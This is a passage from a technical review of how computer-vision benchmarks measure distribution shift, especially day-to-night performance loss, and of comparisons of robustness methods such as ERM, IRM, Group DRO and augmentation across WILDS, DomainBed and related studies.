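| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

In this mixed-to-test comparison, having no night images in training lowered the score by 13.7 points. The test images are the same in every row, so their difficulty can't explain the difference, and neither can the amount of training data. The first 5,000 night images recovered 10.1 of the 13.7 points, and the next 15,000 recovered only 3.6. A model trained on a set that is seven-eighths daytime can therefore show little effect from the shift, which makes the WILDS result less surprising. Interpreting a day-to-night score requires knowing whether the "day" training set contained any night images.

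Xu used only one random seed, so differences as small as the 0.7 points between 10,000 and 15,000 night images may be noise, though a difference of 10 points is much less likely to be. Xu reports no daytime scores for the detectors, so the table measures the effect of the shift but not how much harder night is than day. It is also somewhat unclear which images counted as day. According to WILDS, only about half of BDD100K's 70,000 training images are from daytime, fewer than the 40,000 Xu used. Some of Xu's images may show dawn or dusk, in which case a strictly daytime training set might have done even worse.

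The converted images helped most when the training data had no real night images, raising the score from 31.8 to 37.9. But CycleGAN, the program that converted them, was trained on 4,386 real night photographs. The objects in these photographs did not have to be labelled, which saves work. However, training directly on about the same number of labelled night photographs raised the score by 10.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the converted images.

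A second study, *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025), reports a far larger effect. Mishra and Lone collected about 10,000 night images from six districts of India, about 6,000 of which contain signs. To see what the new data added, they took eight sign classes also found in an existing Indian daytime dataset and trained each model in three ways: on the daytime data, on the daytime data plus an equal amount of night data, and on night data alone. They tested every model on night images, using five different splits of the data.

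The detector YOLO-TS had an mAP of 5.31% after daytime training, 91.82% after joint training and 92.06% after night training. The researchers' own detector, LENS-Net, had mAPs of 5.87%, 94.32% and 93.82%, respectively. The gap between daytime training and the other two was much smaller when the researchers cut out each sign and the models only had to classify it. YOLO-TS classified 71.81% of the signs correctly after daytime training, 93.92% after joint training and 96.85% after night training.

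Mishra and Lone say that matching the amount of night data to the amount of day data isolates the effect of night from that of data volume. It doesn't fully separate them, because the joint training set is twice as large as the daytime one. Xu's design separates them better by swapping images and keeping the total fixed. Extra data alone would hardly lift a detector from 5% to 92%, though, so the difference in training set size is not the main problem.

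The main problem is that the daytime images come from another dataset. The cameras, the roads, the size of the signs in the frame and the annotators' habits may all differ between the two, and a detector that learned to find large, centred signs could fail on small ones even in daylight. Xu's day-trained detector, which stayed within one dataset, kept about 70% of the best mix's score, while YOLO-TS kept 6%. The tasks and detectors differ too, so this is only a rough comparison, but it makes darkness alone an unlikely explanation for an 86-point loss.

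Mishra and Lone also collected 1,012 daytime images on the same routes. If someone labelled the signs in these images, the day-trained detectors could be tested on them. A score near 90% would point to night as the cause, and a score near 5% would point to the change of dataset.

The choice of ID comparison also affects the sign-naming results. YOLO-TS scored 22.1 points lower with daytime training than with joint training, and 25.0 points lower than with night training. This fits the warning that a mixed-to-test comparison may understate the loss. Another possible reason for the difference is that the joint set contained only a subset of the night images, so the night-trained model may have had more of them to learn from.

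### Testing models that nobody retrains

Retraining is practical for a small detector but much less so for a large vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words and has usually learned from a vast collection that outsiders can't inspect. Researchers can still control the test images. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the 3D program Blender to render scenes with exactly one person, 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from the camera, lit for morning, noon, evening or midnight. They asked each model whether a person was visible. Rendering avoids the changes in traffic, weather and streets that complicate real recordings.

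The tests covered 16 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a conventional detector, YOLO11x. Averaged over the three distances, GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.5% by day to 64.3% at midnight, and YOLO11x fell from 78.0% to 54.7%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the open models are small, so these figures do not describe the best systems of 2026.

The correct answers also change between day and night. By day the answer appears always to be "yes", since every scene contains a person. At night a person standing in a dark field may be invisible, which makes the correct answer "no". Yee and colleagues had people judge 2,000 images, trained a classifier on those judgements, and used it to label the remaining midnight images.

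At 23 metres, SmolVLM2-500M, one of the weakest models, got 33.1% of the midnight images right. Its other reported score is what a model that always answers "no" would get, so about a third of those images must be labelled as having no visible person. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% by day and about 67% at midnight. That drop would come from the change in labels and have nothing to do with vision.

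The results at 5.4 metres are better evidence, because only about 8% of the midnight images at that distance seem to be labelled "no". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy there fell from 99.0% to 69.3%, an error rate of about 31%. It could have wrongly reported a visible person when the label was "no" in at most about 8% of the images, so in at least about 23% it missed someone whom the labels mark as visible. The labelling classifier agreed with human judgements only about 90% of the time, so some of these misses may be labelling errors, but probably not most of them.

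Yee and colleagues also brightened and cleaned up the midnight images with software that imitates a night-vision camera. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 64.3% to 76.4%, so the dark images contained at least some of the information it had missed, and a better model could in principle have used it. Brightening didn't help every model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 78.7% to 74.7%. The experiment shows that changing the light was enough to make the models fail. Because the models weren't retrained, it doesn't show whether they failed because they had seen too few dark images or because dark images are hard for models of this kind.

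Some benchmarks have no daytime images. Takken and You (2026) collected dashcam footage filmed at night in six cities for *NightSteps*, which tests predictions of whether a pedestrian will cross the road. People predicted correctly 88.17% of the time, ChatGPT 79.13% and Gemini 60%. These scores cannot show how much darkness reduced accuracy, because the same people and models might do equally badly by day.

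Comparing ChatGPT's scores with published daytime results would not isolate the effect of night. Takken and You cite a recent model that reached 89% and 93% on two widely used datasets, one with no night footage and the other with only 3 night clips out of 347, but that is a different model tested on different streets.

A night-only test can still rank systems for use at night, and a human score gives some idea of how well the task can be done from the footage. People did 9 points better than ChatGPT, so at least some of ChatGPT's errors were avoidable. The footage is probably easier than real night driving, because Takken and You kept only stretches in which pedestrians are clearly visible. They also used a detector to find the pedestrians, so anyone it missed in the dark would not be in the test.

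### Choosing a model with too few night images

Most buyers of an AI system want to know which of two models to use, and a test set with few night images can lead them to choose the wrong one. Suppose that a model trained only on day images scores 90% by day and 70% at night, while a model trained on both scores 89% and 75%. The day-trained model gets the higher overall score if its 1-point lead by day outweighs its 5-point deficit at night. If w is the share of test images taken at night, this happens when 1 × (1 − w) > 5 × w, or when fewer than one image in six was taken at night. But the model trained on both would be more accurate in a car that does a third of its driving in the dark.

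Hashemi and colleagues reproduced this situation with two datasets. In the first, the model classifies wildlife camera photographs by whether they contain an animal. In the second, BDD100K, it detects objects. They reduced the night images in each test set to 100, alongside 864 daytime images from the wildlife cameras and 1,000 from BDD100K. For each dataset, they trained one model on daytime images and another on the same images plus night ones.

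Their method for repairing such a test set has three stages. First, a model that matches images with descriptions sorts the test images into pairs of opposite conditions, such as day and night or clear and rainy. It found the night images with 95% precision and recall on the wildlife photographs and 98% on BDD100K. The researchers then look at how a vision model represents the images internally. If most images of a rare condition fall into one cluster, they take this as a sign that the condition affects the model and is worth testing. Night ranked first in both datasets, with 79% and 81% of its images in a single cluster.

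In the second stage, an image generator turns the daytime test images into night images, which keep their original labels. In the third, the researchers check whether the new images are closer to real night images than the daytime ones are, again in a model's internal representation. They use the synthetic images only to test models.

The table gives the wildlife results as F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of animals it finds, and the BDD100K results as mAP.

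| Test images | Wildlife, day-only model | Wildlife, day-and-night model | BDD100K, day-only model | BDD100K, day-and-night model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Synthetic night | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Synthetic night, generator from the other dataset | 0.282 | 0.341 | 0.366 | 0.409 |
| Test set short of night | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
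| The same plus synthetic night | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| The same plus real night | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

On both datasets, the day-only model scored better on the test set with too few night images, and adding either real or synthetic night images reversed the ranking. The evidence is strong for the wildlife photographs because the day-only model hardly works at night, when most of the images are greyscale infrared and look very different from colour photographs.

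On BDD100K, the day-only model led by only 0.005 before the repair and trailed by 0.014 after it. Hashemi and colleagues call the second margin significant, but they report no repeated training runs, and a difference that small could easily come from chance. In the wildlife results, the day-and-night model has the same score, 0.694, on the test set with few night images as on daytime images alone. This is odd because about a tenth of that test set should be night images, on which the model does much worse.

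The synthetic images are better for ranking the models than for predicting their scores. With synthetic night images added, both BDD100K detectors score about 0.025 lower than with real ones. An evaluator using the synthetic images would still choose the better detector. However, if the evaluator required a score of at least 0.42, they would reject both detectors, including the day-and-night model, which scores 0.443 with real images.

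Hashemi and colleagues first tried to make the night images with a general image editor and written instructions, but found that it did very poorly. A synthetic test image has to look like night as that particular camera records it, or the test measures the wrong thing. They therefore trained one generator on real day and night images from the wildlife cameras and another on real images from BDD100K. The training images did not have to be paired or have their objects labelled.

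To check whether the choice of generator mattered, they swapped the generators. When applied to wildlife photographs, the generator trained on street scenes produced dark colour images instead of infrared ones. The day-only model scored 0.282 on these images, almost four times its score on real night images, and its deficit shrank from 0.372 to 0.059.

On BDD100K, swapping the generators made almost no difference to the scores. Yet in the researchers' own check, the wildlife generator's street images were further from real night images than the unedited daytime ones were. This is a reason to be suspicious of how well the synthetic scores match the real ones on this dataset. Hashemi and colleagues think that their generators blur fine detail, which detectors need for small objects. Part of the drop from 0.526 to about 0.37 may therefore come from the blur rather than the darkness. They could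 test this by passing daytime images through a generator trained to keep them in daylight and measuring how much the detectors' scores fall.

The method also requires real night images, which limits who can use it. It is intended for evaluators who don't have the training data, but its generators were trained on the training splits of the two datasets. An evaluator with only 100 night images would have to find more from the same kind of camera. It might then be simpler to label a few hundred of those and test on them. The method makes most sense where unlabelled night footage is plentiful and labelling is expensive.

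### The same night, different costs

As at the start of this discussion, the drop in scores on real images can be split into the part that training on night images recovers and the part that remains. On BDD100K, the day-only detector's score fell by 0.172 from day to night, and training on night images as well would have recovered 0.057 of that, about a third. On the wildlife photographs, the score fell by 0.638, and night training would have recovered 0.372, more than half. These shares are approximate because the models trained on both day and night images had about twice as many training images in total, which may explain some of their advantage.

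Xu ran the same comparison on the same dataset and found that leaving night images out of training lowered mAP by 13.7 points, compared with 5.7 for Hashemi and colleagues. Xu trained YOLOv5s on 40,000 images, whereas Hashemi and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN detector already trained on other data and trained it further on 5,000 daytime images taken in clear weather. The earlier training may have included night scenes, which would have made the shift smaller.

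No single number therefore describes how much performance drops at night on BDD100K. By changing only the training mix, Xu showed that a lack of night images caused a particular detector to fail on objects it could otherwise have found, and that adding a few thousand such images would mostly fix the problem. An engineer using the same detector on similar roads can apply this result, but one with another detector, another task or a training set that already contains some night images would have to run the experiment again.

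## Comparisons of methods across several shifts, alone and combined

An engineer would rather have a training method that makes models robust in general than repeat Xu's experiment for every new detector and road. Such a method would have to help at night, in a new hospital and with a new camera, and also when two conditions change together. Researchers have looked for one by running the same methods on many different shifts. The comparisons from 2020 to 2022 used networks that are small by current standards, so their scores are out of date, but a large study from 2025 used the same kinds of shift and many of the same methods.

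### Three methods on the WILDS datasets

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that, unlike ERM, use the domain labels in the training data:

- *CORAL* adds a penalty to the training loss when the features that a network computes have different averages or covariances in different domains.
- *IRM* (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty when the best final classifier for those features differs between domains.
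- *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on whichever training domain has the highest loss.

The table gives four of the ten results. The wildlife score is the F1 score averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The other scores are accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
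| Tissue slides, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Online comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

ERM had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. DomainBed, a test suite discussed in the next section, gave a similar result. The ranking of methods on the tissue slides means little, because accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between training runs. But IRM's score on the wildlife photographs is far too low to be chance.

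The methods clearly succeed only on the online comments. The task is to flag toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, such as Muslim or female. All of these groups occur in training, but some are rare, so this is a subpopulation shift. Group DRO gives the rare groups more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to the same reweighting, because their code for both methods also showed the network more examples from the minority group. The penalties may have contributed nothing. For a car, this suggests that reweighting could help if the training set has a few night images, but it is not evidence that any of these methods can make up for having none.

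### Several shifts from the same images

The WILDS datasets differ in task, type of data and shift all at once, so their results can't show which of these determines whether a method works. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, instead made several shifts out of the same images. They describe each image x by a list of attributes, y¹ to yᴷ, one of which is the label. The joint distribution is then

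p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

They assume that the second factor, what an image looks like given its attributes, is the same in training and testing. Only the frequency of each combination of attributes changes. In the test set all combinations are equally common, and the training set departs from this in one of three ways:

- In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute goes together with the label in training. For example, nearly all lorries appear by day and nearly all cars at night.
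- In *low-data drift*, one value of an attribute is scarce in training, such as a few night images among thousands taken by day.
- In *unseen data shift*, that value is missing from training altogether.

Wiles and colleagues tested 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. The best method depended on the shift. Against spurious correlations, it was a method related to CycleGAN, the converter Xu used. That method redrew each training image with a different value of the correlated attribute. When a value was scarce in the training data, the best method was pretraining the network on ImageNet before training it on the task.

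The best method also depended on the dataset. When a value was missing, pretraining performed best on the four datasets of simple shapes and toys. On tissue slides, the best methods were augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and DANN, which trains a network to produce features from which a second network can't identify an image's domain. On wildlife photographs, two plain architectures performed best without any special method. Wiles and colleagues conclude that one can't choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

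### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, suggested that one could choose in advance by measuring the shift first. They separate the features that determine the label from all other features, z, and write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Some values of z occur in only one of the two, and they call this set S. The values that occur in both form the set T. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features from S, and correlation shift measures how differently the features in T go together with the label y:

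D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. If time of day is the only such feature, the integrals become sums. If all training images show day and all test images show night, D_div is ½(1 + 1) = 1. In a second case, half the images in each set show night. Cars appear in 90% of night images and 10% of day images in training, but in 10% of night images and 90% of day images in testing. Day and night appear in both sets, so D_div is 0, while D_cor is ½(½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.6) = 0.8.

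The definition is awkward for rare conditions. If 3% of the training images show night, then night belongs to T, and D_div falls from 1 to about 0.49. If the share were one in a million, D_div would still fall to about 0.5. In practice, Ye and colleagues estimate p and q from the features of a network trained to tell training images from test images, and they treat values close to zero as zero. The result for a rare condition therefore depends on the threshold they choose.

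They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each dataset, a method earned +1 if it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it fell short by more than that, and 0 otherwise. No method had a positive total on both groups. Five had a positive total on one and a negative total on the other:

| Method | What it does | Diversity total | Correlation total |
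|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | mutes the features a network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | makes features similarly distributed across domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | evens out the loss across training domains | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | minimises the loss on the worst domain | −1 | +1 |

The accuracies show a less clear division between the methods than the totals do. VREx and Group DRO have positive totals only because of one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are tinted red or green. VREx scored 56.3% there against 29.9% for ERM, but on the other two correlation datasets, which contain real photographs, neither method differed from ERM by more than the standard error. RSC had the best score of all on one of those two. MMD has a total of +2 on the diversity datasets although its average accuracy there was lower than ERM's,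 69.7% against 70.5%, because the totals give a loss of 4.3 points on one dataset no more weight than a gain of 0.2 on another. Ye and colleagues warn that the totals do not show any method to be definitely better. Their results are decent evidence that none of these methods is reliably better than ERM, and much weaker evidence that each suits a particular kind of shift.

### Putting several shifts into one training set

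Most of these comparisons introduce one shift at a time. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues had defined.

One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of simple drawings. The label is the shape (square, ellipse or heart), and the other attributes are the colour of the object, the colour of the background and the size, with three values each. That makes 81 combinations, all equally common in the test set. Jeon and colleagues create a shift by choosing which drawings to put in the training set:

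- For a spurious correlation, they take red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, plus 1% of counterexamples.
- For a scarce value, they take many yellow and blue objects but few red ones.
- For an unseen value, they leave out blue objects altogether.

These comparisons combine shifts by applying each to a different attribute. For example, in the training data, shape may correlate with object colour while one background colour is missing.

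Jeon and colleagues created shifts in five datasets: dSprites, two others of simple objects (one of which, SmallNORB, includes lighting among its attributes), photographs of faces and photographs of clothes. Each dataset has three attributes to work with, which allows nine single shifts, 18 combinations of two and six combinations of three, or 33 in total. With three unmodified WILDS datasets added (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides), this gives 168 pairs of training and test sets. The team ran 26 methods on these pairs and trained over 100,000 models.

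On average, two shifts were harder than one, and three were harder than two. The exception was spurious correlation, which was the hardest single shift and was harder than a scarce value and an unseen value together. Adding a scarce or unseen value to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further. Jeon and colleagues base this comparison mainly on dSprites and the faces, where they could keep the training sets the same size. In another dataset, the training set with a spurious correlation had 65 images and the one with a scarce value had 624, so a difference in accuracy could reflect the amount of data.

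Jeon and colleagues describe the hardest shift as dominating the others. A simpler explanation may be that accuracy had almost no room left to fall. A model that named shapes purely by colour would be right on 99% of the training images but on only a third of the test images, which is chance, so an unfamiliar background couldn't make it much worse. Jeon and colleagues may also have favoured such models by tuning each method on validation images with the same spurious correlation as the training images. Ye and colleagues avoided this on two of their correlation datasets by tuning on the test domain, known as oracle selection, but this uses information that a developer would not have. If near-chance accuracy explains the result, the second shift could start to matter as soon as someone fixed the spurious correlation.

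Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under the others, even if its inventors designed it for just one. The table shows average accuracies on the five resampled datasets ("controlled") and the three WILDS datasets ("natural"). De-biasing methods target spurious correlations, worst-case methods target scarce values, and single-domain methods target unseen values. IRM and its relatives are meant for all three.

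| Method | Controlled | Controlled, pretrained | Natural | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a small standard network | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet50, a larger one | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Augmentation (average of 4) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| De-biasing (3) | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case (2) | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Single-domain (4) | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
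| IRM and relatives (3) | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

Pretraining made by far the largest difference, adding 19 points to ResNet18 on the controlled datasets and nearly 8 on the natural ones. Augmentation was the best of the other approaches on the controlled datasets. On the natural datasets, it was best only in the group averages for pretrained networks, although Jeon and colleagues make the claim more broadly. Without pretraining, all four augmentation methods did worse on the natural datasets than a plain ResNet18.

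Even the advantage with pretraining may be small. Jeon and colleagues state that all methods used ResNet18, which would put the gain from augmentation at 6.7 points. But in their figures for computing requirements on the wildlife photographs, the augmented models use exactly as much memory as a plain ResNet50 and more than three times as much as a plain ResNet18. If the natural results come from the larger network, the gain is only about half a point.

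The 26 methods include several foundation models (large models trained on broad data), which had to name the class without any training on the task. They averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the natural ones. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about images, scored between 49.0% and 86.4% on dSprites, depending on how the instruction was worded. Jeon and colleagues report the result for the best instruction, which favors these models. But the low scores on natural datasets understate what the models can learn. After some training on the satellite images, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 16.3% to 72.7%, compared with 51.7% for the best of the smaller networks.

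### Whether the two large studies disagree

Wiles and colleagues found results that were "not consistent over different datasets and shifts", while Jeon and colleagues found that gains tend to carry over. The two findings mostly concern different questions. Suppose that augmentation adds 6 points under a spurious correlation and 3 under an unseen value, while pretraining adds 4 and 8. Both methods help under both shifts, which fits Jeon and colleagues' finding, even though the best method changes from one shift to the other, as in Wiles and colleagues' results.

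The data in each study fit the other's conclusion fairly well. Wiles and colleagues report that pretraining and a simple form of augmentation generally improved on the baseline under all three shifts. In Jeon and colleagues' results, the order of the methods changes a lot between natural datasets. L2D, which trains a network to restyle the training images, was the best of 20 pretrained models on the tissue slides, with 94.9%, but came 14th on the wildlife photographs and 15th on the satellite images.

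Researchers may still disagree about how far gains carry over, and the answer probably depends on the attributes. Wiles and colleagues showed this by swapping the label and the attribute in dSprites. The methods differed in how well they named the shape of an object in an unseen colour, but all were almost perfect at naming the colour of an unseen shape. Both are unseen data shifts on the same drawings, so knowing the type of shift is not enough to predict how hard it will be.

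Jeon and colleagues averaged over three attributes per dataset, which hides such differences. Their choice of attributes also favours augmentation. In dSprites and one other dataset, the attributes are object colour, background colour and size. The usual augmentations recolour and crop images, and cropping changes how large an object appears, so a network trained on these copies has in effect already been trained on new colours and sizes. Jeon and colleagues recognised this danger when they considered creating extra attributes by adding noise or snow to images, but it also applies to their main experiments. Wiles and colleagues found recolouring essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on tissue slides, perhaps because stain colour helps to identify a tumour.

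The shift from day to night is somewhere between these cases, since darkening the training images imitates only part of it. Good results for augmentation on coloured shapes are therefore weak evidence that it will help on streets at night.

Gains on synthetic data can also disappear on natural data. PnD, a de-biasing method, beat the plain ResNet18 by 5.7 points on the controlled datasets without pretraining but fell 3.9 points behind it on the natural ones. Each natural dataset has only one fixed mixture of shifts, so it can't show whether a gain under one shift carries over to another. Almost all the evidence that gains carry over comes from the controlled datasets.

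The gains from augmentation in Jeon and colleagues' tests may have little to do with shifts, since every augmentation method also helped when the training and test sets had the same distribution. Their training sets are small, often a few hundred images or fewer, and altered copies are most useful when there are few originals. A network that learns shapes better from 200 images will probably do better under every shift, for the same reason that it does better without one. A later section covers the relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

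### A regional gap that appears only over time

When shifts combine, testing each one alone can miss a failure. The satellite images in WILDS come from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), and the task is to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The images come from five regions of the world, with far fewer from Africa than from the Americas.

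Koh and colleagues found no real difference in accuracy between regions on images from the training years, but a gap appeared on later images, where accuracy in the worst region was only 32.3%. Comparing years alone, with accuracy averaged over all regions, would have shown a drop but not where it was concentrated.

When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images with later ones, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%, so the later images are not simply too hard to classify. By this mixed-to-test comparison, the shift lowers accuracy in that region by 16.3 points. The shift may affect regions unevenly because a model trained on few images of a region learns to recognize only a narrow range of, say, schools there, and newly built schools can fall outside that range.

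Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) adapted the same data in *Wild-Time* to study time alone. They train models on images from 2002 to 2015 and test them on images from 2016 and 2017, with all five regions in both sets. They report the average accuracy over the test years and the accuracy in the worst year. These scores suit a study of time, but neither separates the results by region, so a model that failed only in a region with few images could still do well on both.

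Yao and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 20% from ID to OOD data across the five datasets in their benchmark. They tried 13 existing approaches, including versions of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO that treat each span of years as a domain, and found no substantial improvement over ERM. Like WILDS, the benchmark includes only datasets with a large drop, so 20% is not an estimate of how much performance usually falls over a few years.

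One shift can make the effect of another worse, but it does not always do so. In another WILDS dataset, where models estimate wealth from satellite images, the performance gap between urban and rural areas widened when models were tested on new countries. In the Amazon reviews, the gap between the reviewers on whom the model performed best and worst was about the same whether or not it had trained on reviews by those people.

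In the closed-loop driving tests described at the start, combining night with urban scenes did not increase the loss, but combining night with a change of season made it much greater.

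## Tests of whether methods are fitted to a benchmark's splits

Researchers use benchmark scores to compare methods and to decide which methods and settings to keep. Critics argue that these decisions rest on a few public splits, each of which is a single instance of a shift. Dark Zurich, for example, shows night in one city through one camera. Part of a method's gain may therefore, they argue, depend on that instance and vanish in another city or with another camera.

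This could happen in two ways. The first is luck. Suppose that 20 settings of a method are equally good and that their scores on a test set vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who keeps the best setting will report a gain of about 0.9 points that isn't real. On new night images from Zurich, the gain would on average disappear.

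The second is a real advantage that doesn't extend beyond the benchmark's conditions. For example, a colour correction might work well under Zurich's street lamps and badly under other lamps. New images from Zurich would confirm the gain, and its limits would show only in images from a different kind of night.

### Three rules for choosing settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Some researchers working on domain generalisation had not reported how they chose these settings, and may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, and ran ERM and eight other methods on it under equal conditions. For each method and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings and applied three rules for choosing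 among them.

Suppose that the domains are dawn, noon, dusk and night, and that night is the test:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of the images from dawn, noon and dusk. The researcher trains one model per combination on the rest, picks the model with the highest accuracy on the images set aside, and tests it on night. The rule assumes that night resembles the training domains.
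- *Leave-one-domain-out* trains three models per combination, each without one of the training domains, and tests each on the domain it missed. The researcher picks the combination with the best average, retrains on all three domains, and tests on night. The rule assumes that all four domains are random draws from one larger population of domains.
- *Oracle selection* picks the model with the highest accuracy on a set of night images kept apart from the final test.

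Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to run a benchmark. They included it for comparison and limited it to one evaluation on the night images per combination, after a fixed number of training steps. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so that their error estimates would account for luck in the search for settings. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

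The table shows average OOD accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains.

| Rule | ERM, all seven datasets | Best other method, all seven | ERM without Colored MNIST | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
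| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, so part of that lead may come from the larger network. The table is a fairer comparison because every method had the same network and the same number of trials.

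IRM's results on Colored MNIST show how much the choice of selection rule can matter. IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points with oracle selection, but the lead disappeared with training-domain validation. Some settings of IRM evidently work on this dataset, but a developer without test data would not have found them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation raised earlier about Jeon and colleagues' tuning: the validation images share the training images' spurious correlation, so validating on them favours models that rely on colour. The paper therefore argues that DomainBed's rules may understate what some methods can do. That objection is reasonable, but a method is of little use to developers if it works only with settings they can't find in advance.

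DomainBed's results do not prove that the earlier methods were fitted to their splits. If researchers had tuned ERM less carefully than their own method, the method's advantage would also shrink once ERM received equal care. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of better tuning helping ERM on the satellite images of WILDS. Koh and colleagues had reported 32.3% accuracy for ERM in the worst region, while Fish, a method designed for domain shifts, reached 34.6%. Irie and colleagues cut ERM's batch size (the number of images per training step) from 64 to 20, raised the learning rate and saved the model more often, and ERM then reached 34.8%.

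This result shows that an ordinary adjustment to the baseline can improve the score as much as a new method does. It doesn't show that ERM is better than Fish, because the standard deviation between training runs is 1.5 points and Fish might also gain from the same changes.

### Validation data from a different domain

WILDS uses a different rule from any of DomainBed's. Its developers set aside whole domains for validation, separate from the training and test domains. In the wildlife dataset, for example, researchers train on photographs from 243 cameras, choose settings on photographs from 32 others, and test on photographs from 48 more.

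Koh and colleagues found that models chosen with such an OOD validation set did at least as well on the test data as models chosen with an ID validation set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite in DomainBed, where training-domain validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains could explain the difference. A model's average score on 32 cameras predicts its score on 48 similar cameras fairly well, but its score on cartoons may be a poor predictor of how it does on sketches.

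They also note that in leave-one-domain-out, researchers choose settings using models trained on only some of the training domains, then apply those settings to a model trained on all of them. This difference matters most when there are few domains. Ye and colleagues point out that Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out removes much of the training data. It also leaves a single domain, from which a network can't learn that the link between colour and label varies. They used an OOD validation set in OoD-Bench partly for this reason, and partly because leave-one-domain-out requires many more training runs.

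The two papers also disagree less than they appear to. Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of the 3.2-point difference between ERM's averages under DomainBed's first two rules. On the other six datasets, the difference is 0.8 points. It seems likely that a separate OOD validation set helps when there are many similar domains, and that no rule that doesn't use the test domain is reliable when there are three or four very different ones.

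Even with many domains, a better validation score may not mean a better test score. Irie and colleagues compared two versions of a model from the same training runs on the wildlife photographs, one chosen by its accuracy on the validation cameras and the other by its F1 score there. The first was more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%).

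They also found that half of the cameras had photographed fewer than five of the 182 classes. This may be part of the reason, because 32 cameras with so few species each can easily have a different mix of animals from the 48 test cameras.

Dusk images would be an obvious validation set for a night benchmark. They would favour models that cope with low light, but also models that cope with dark buildings against a bright sky, which doesn't help at midnight. The labelled dusk images would also be unavailable for training, where they might have been more useful.

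### Corruptions unlike those in the benchmark

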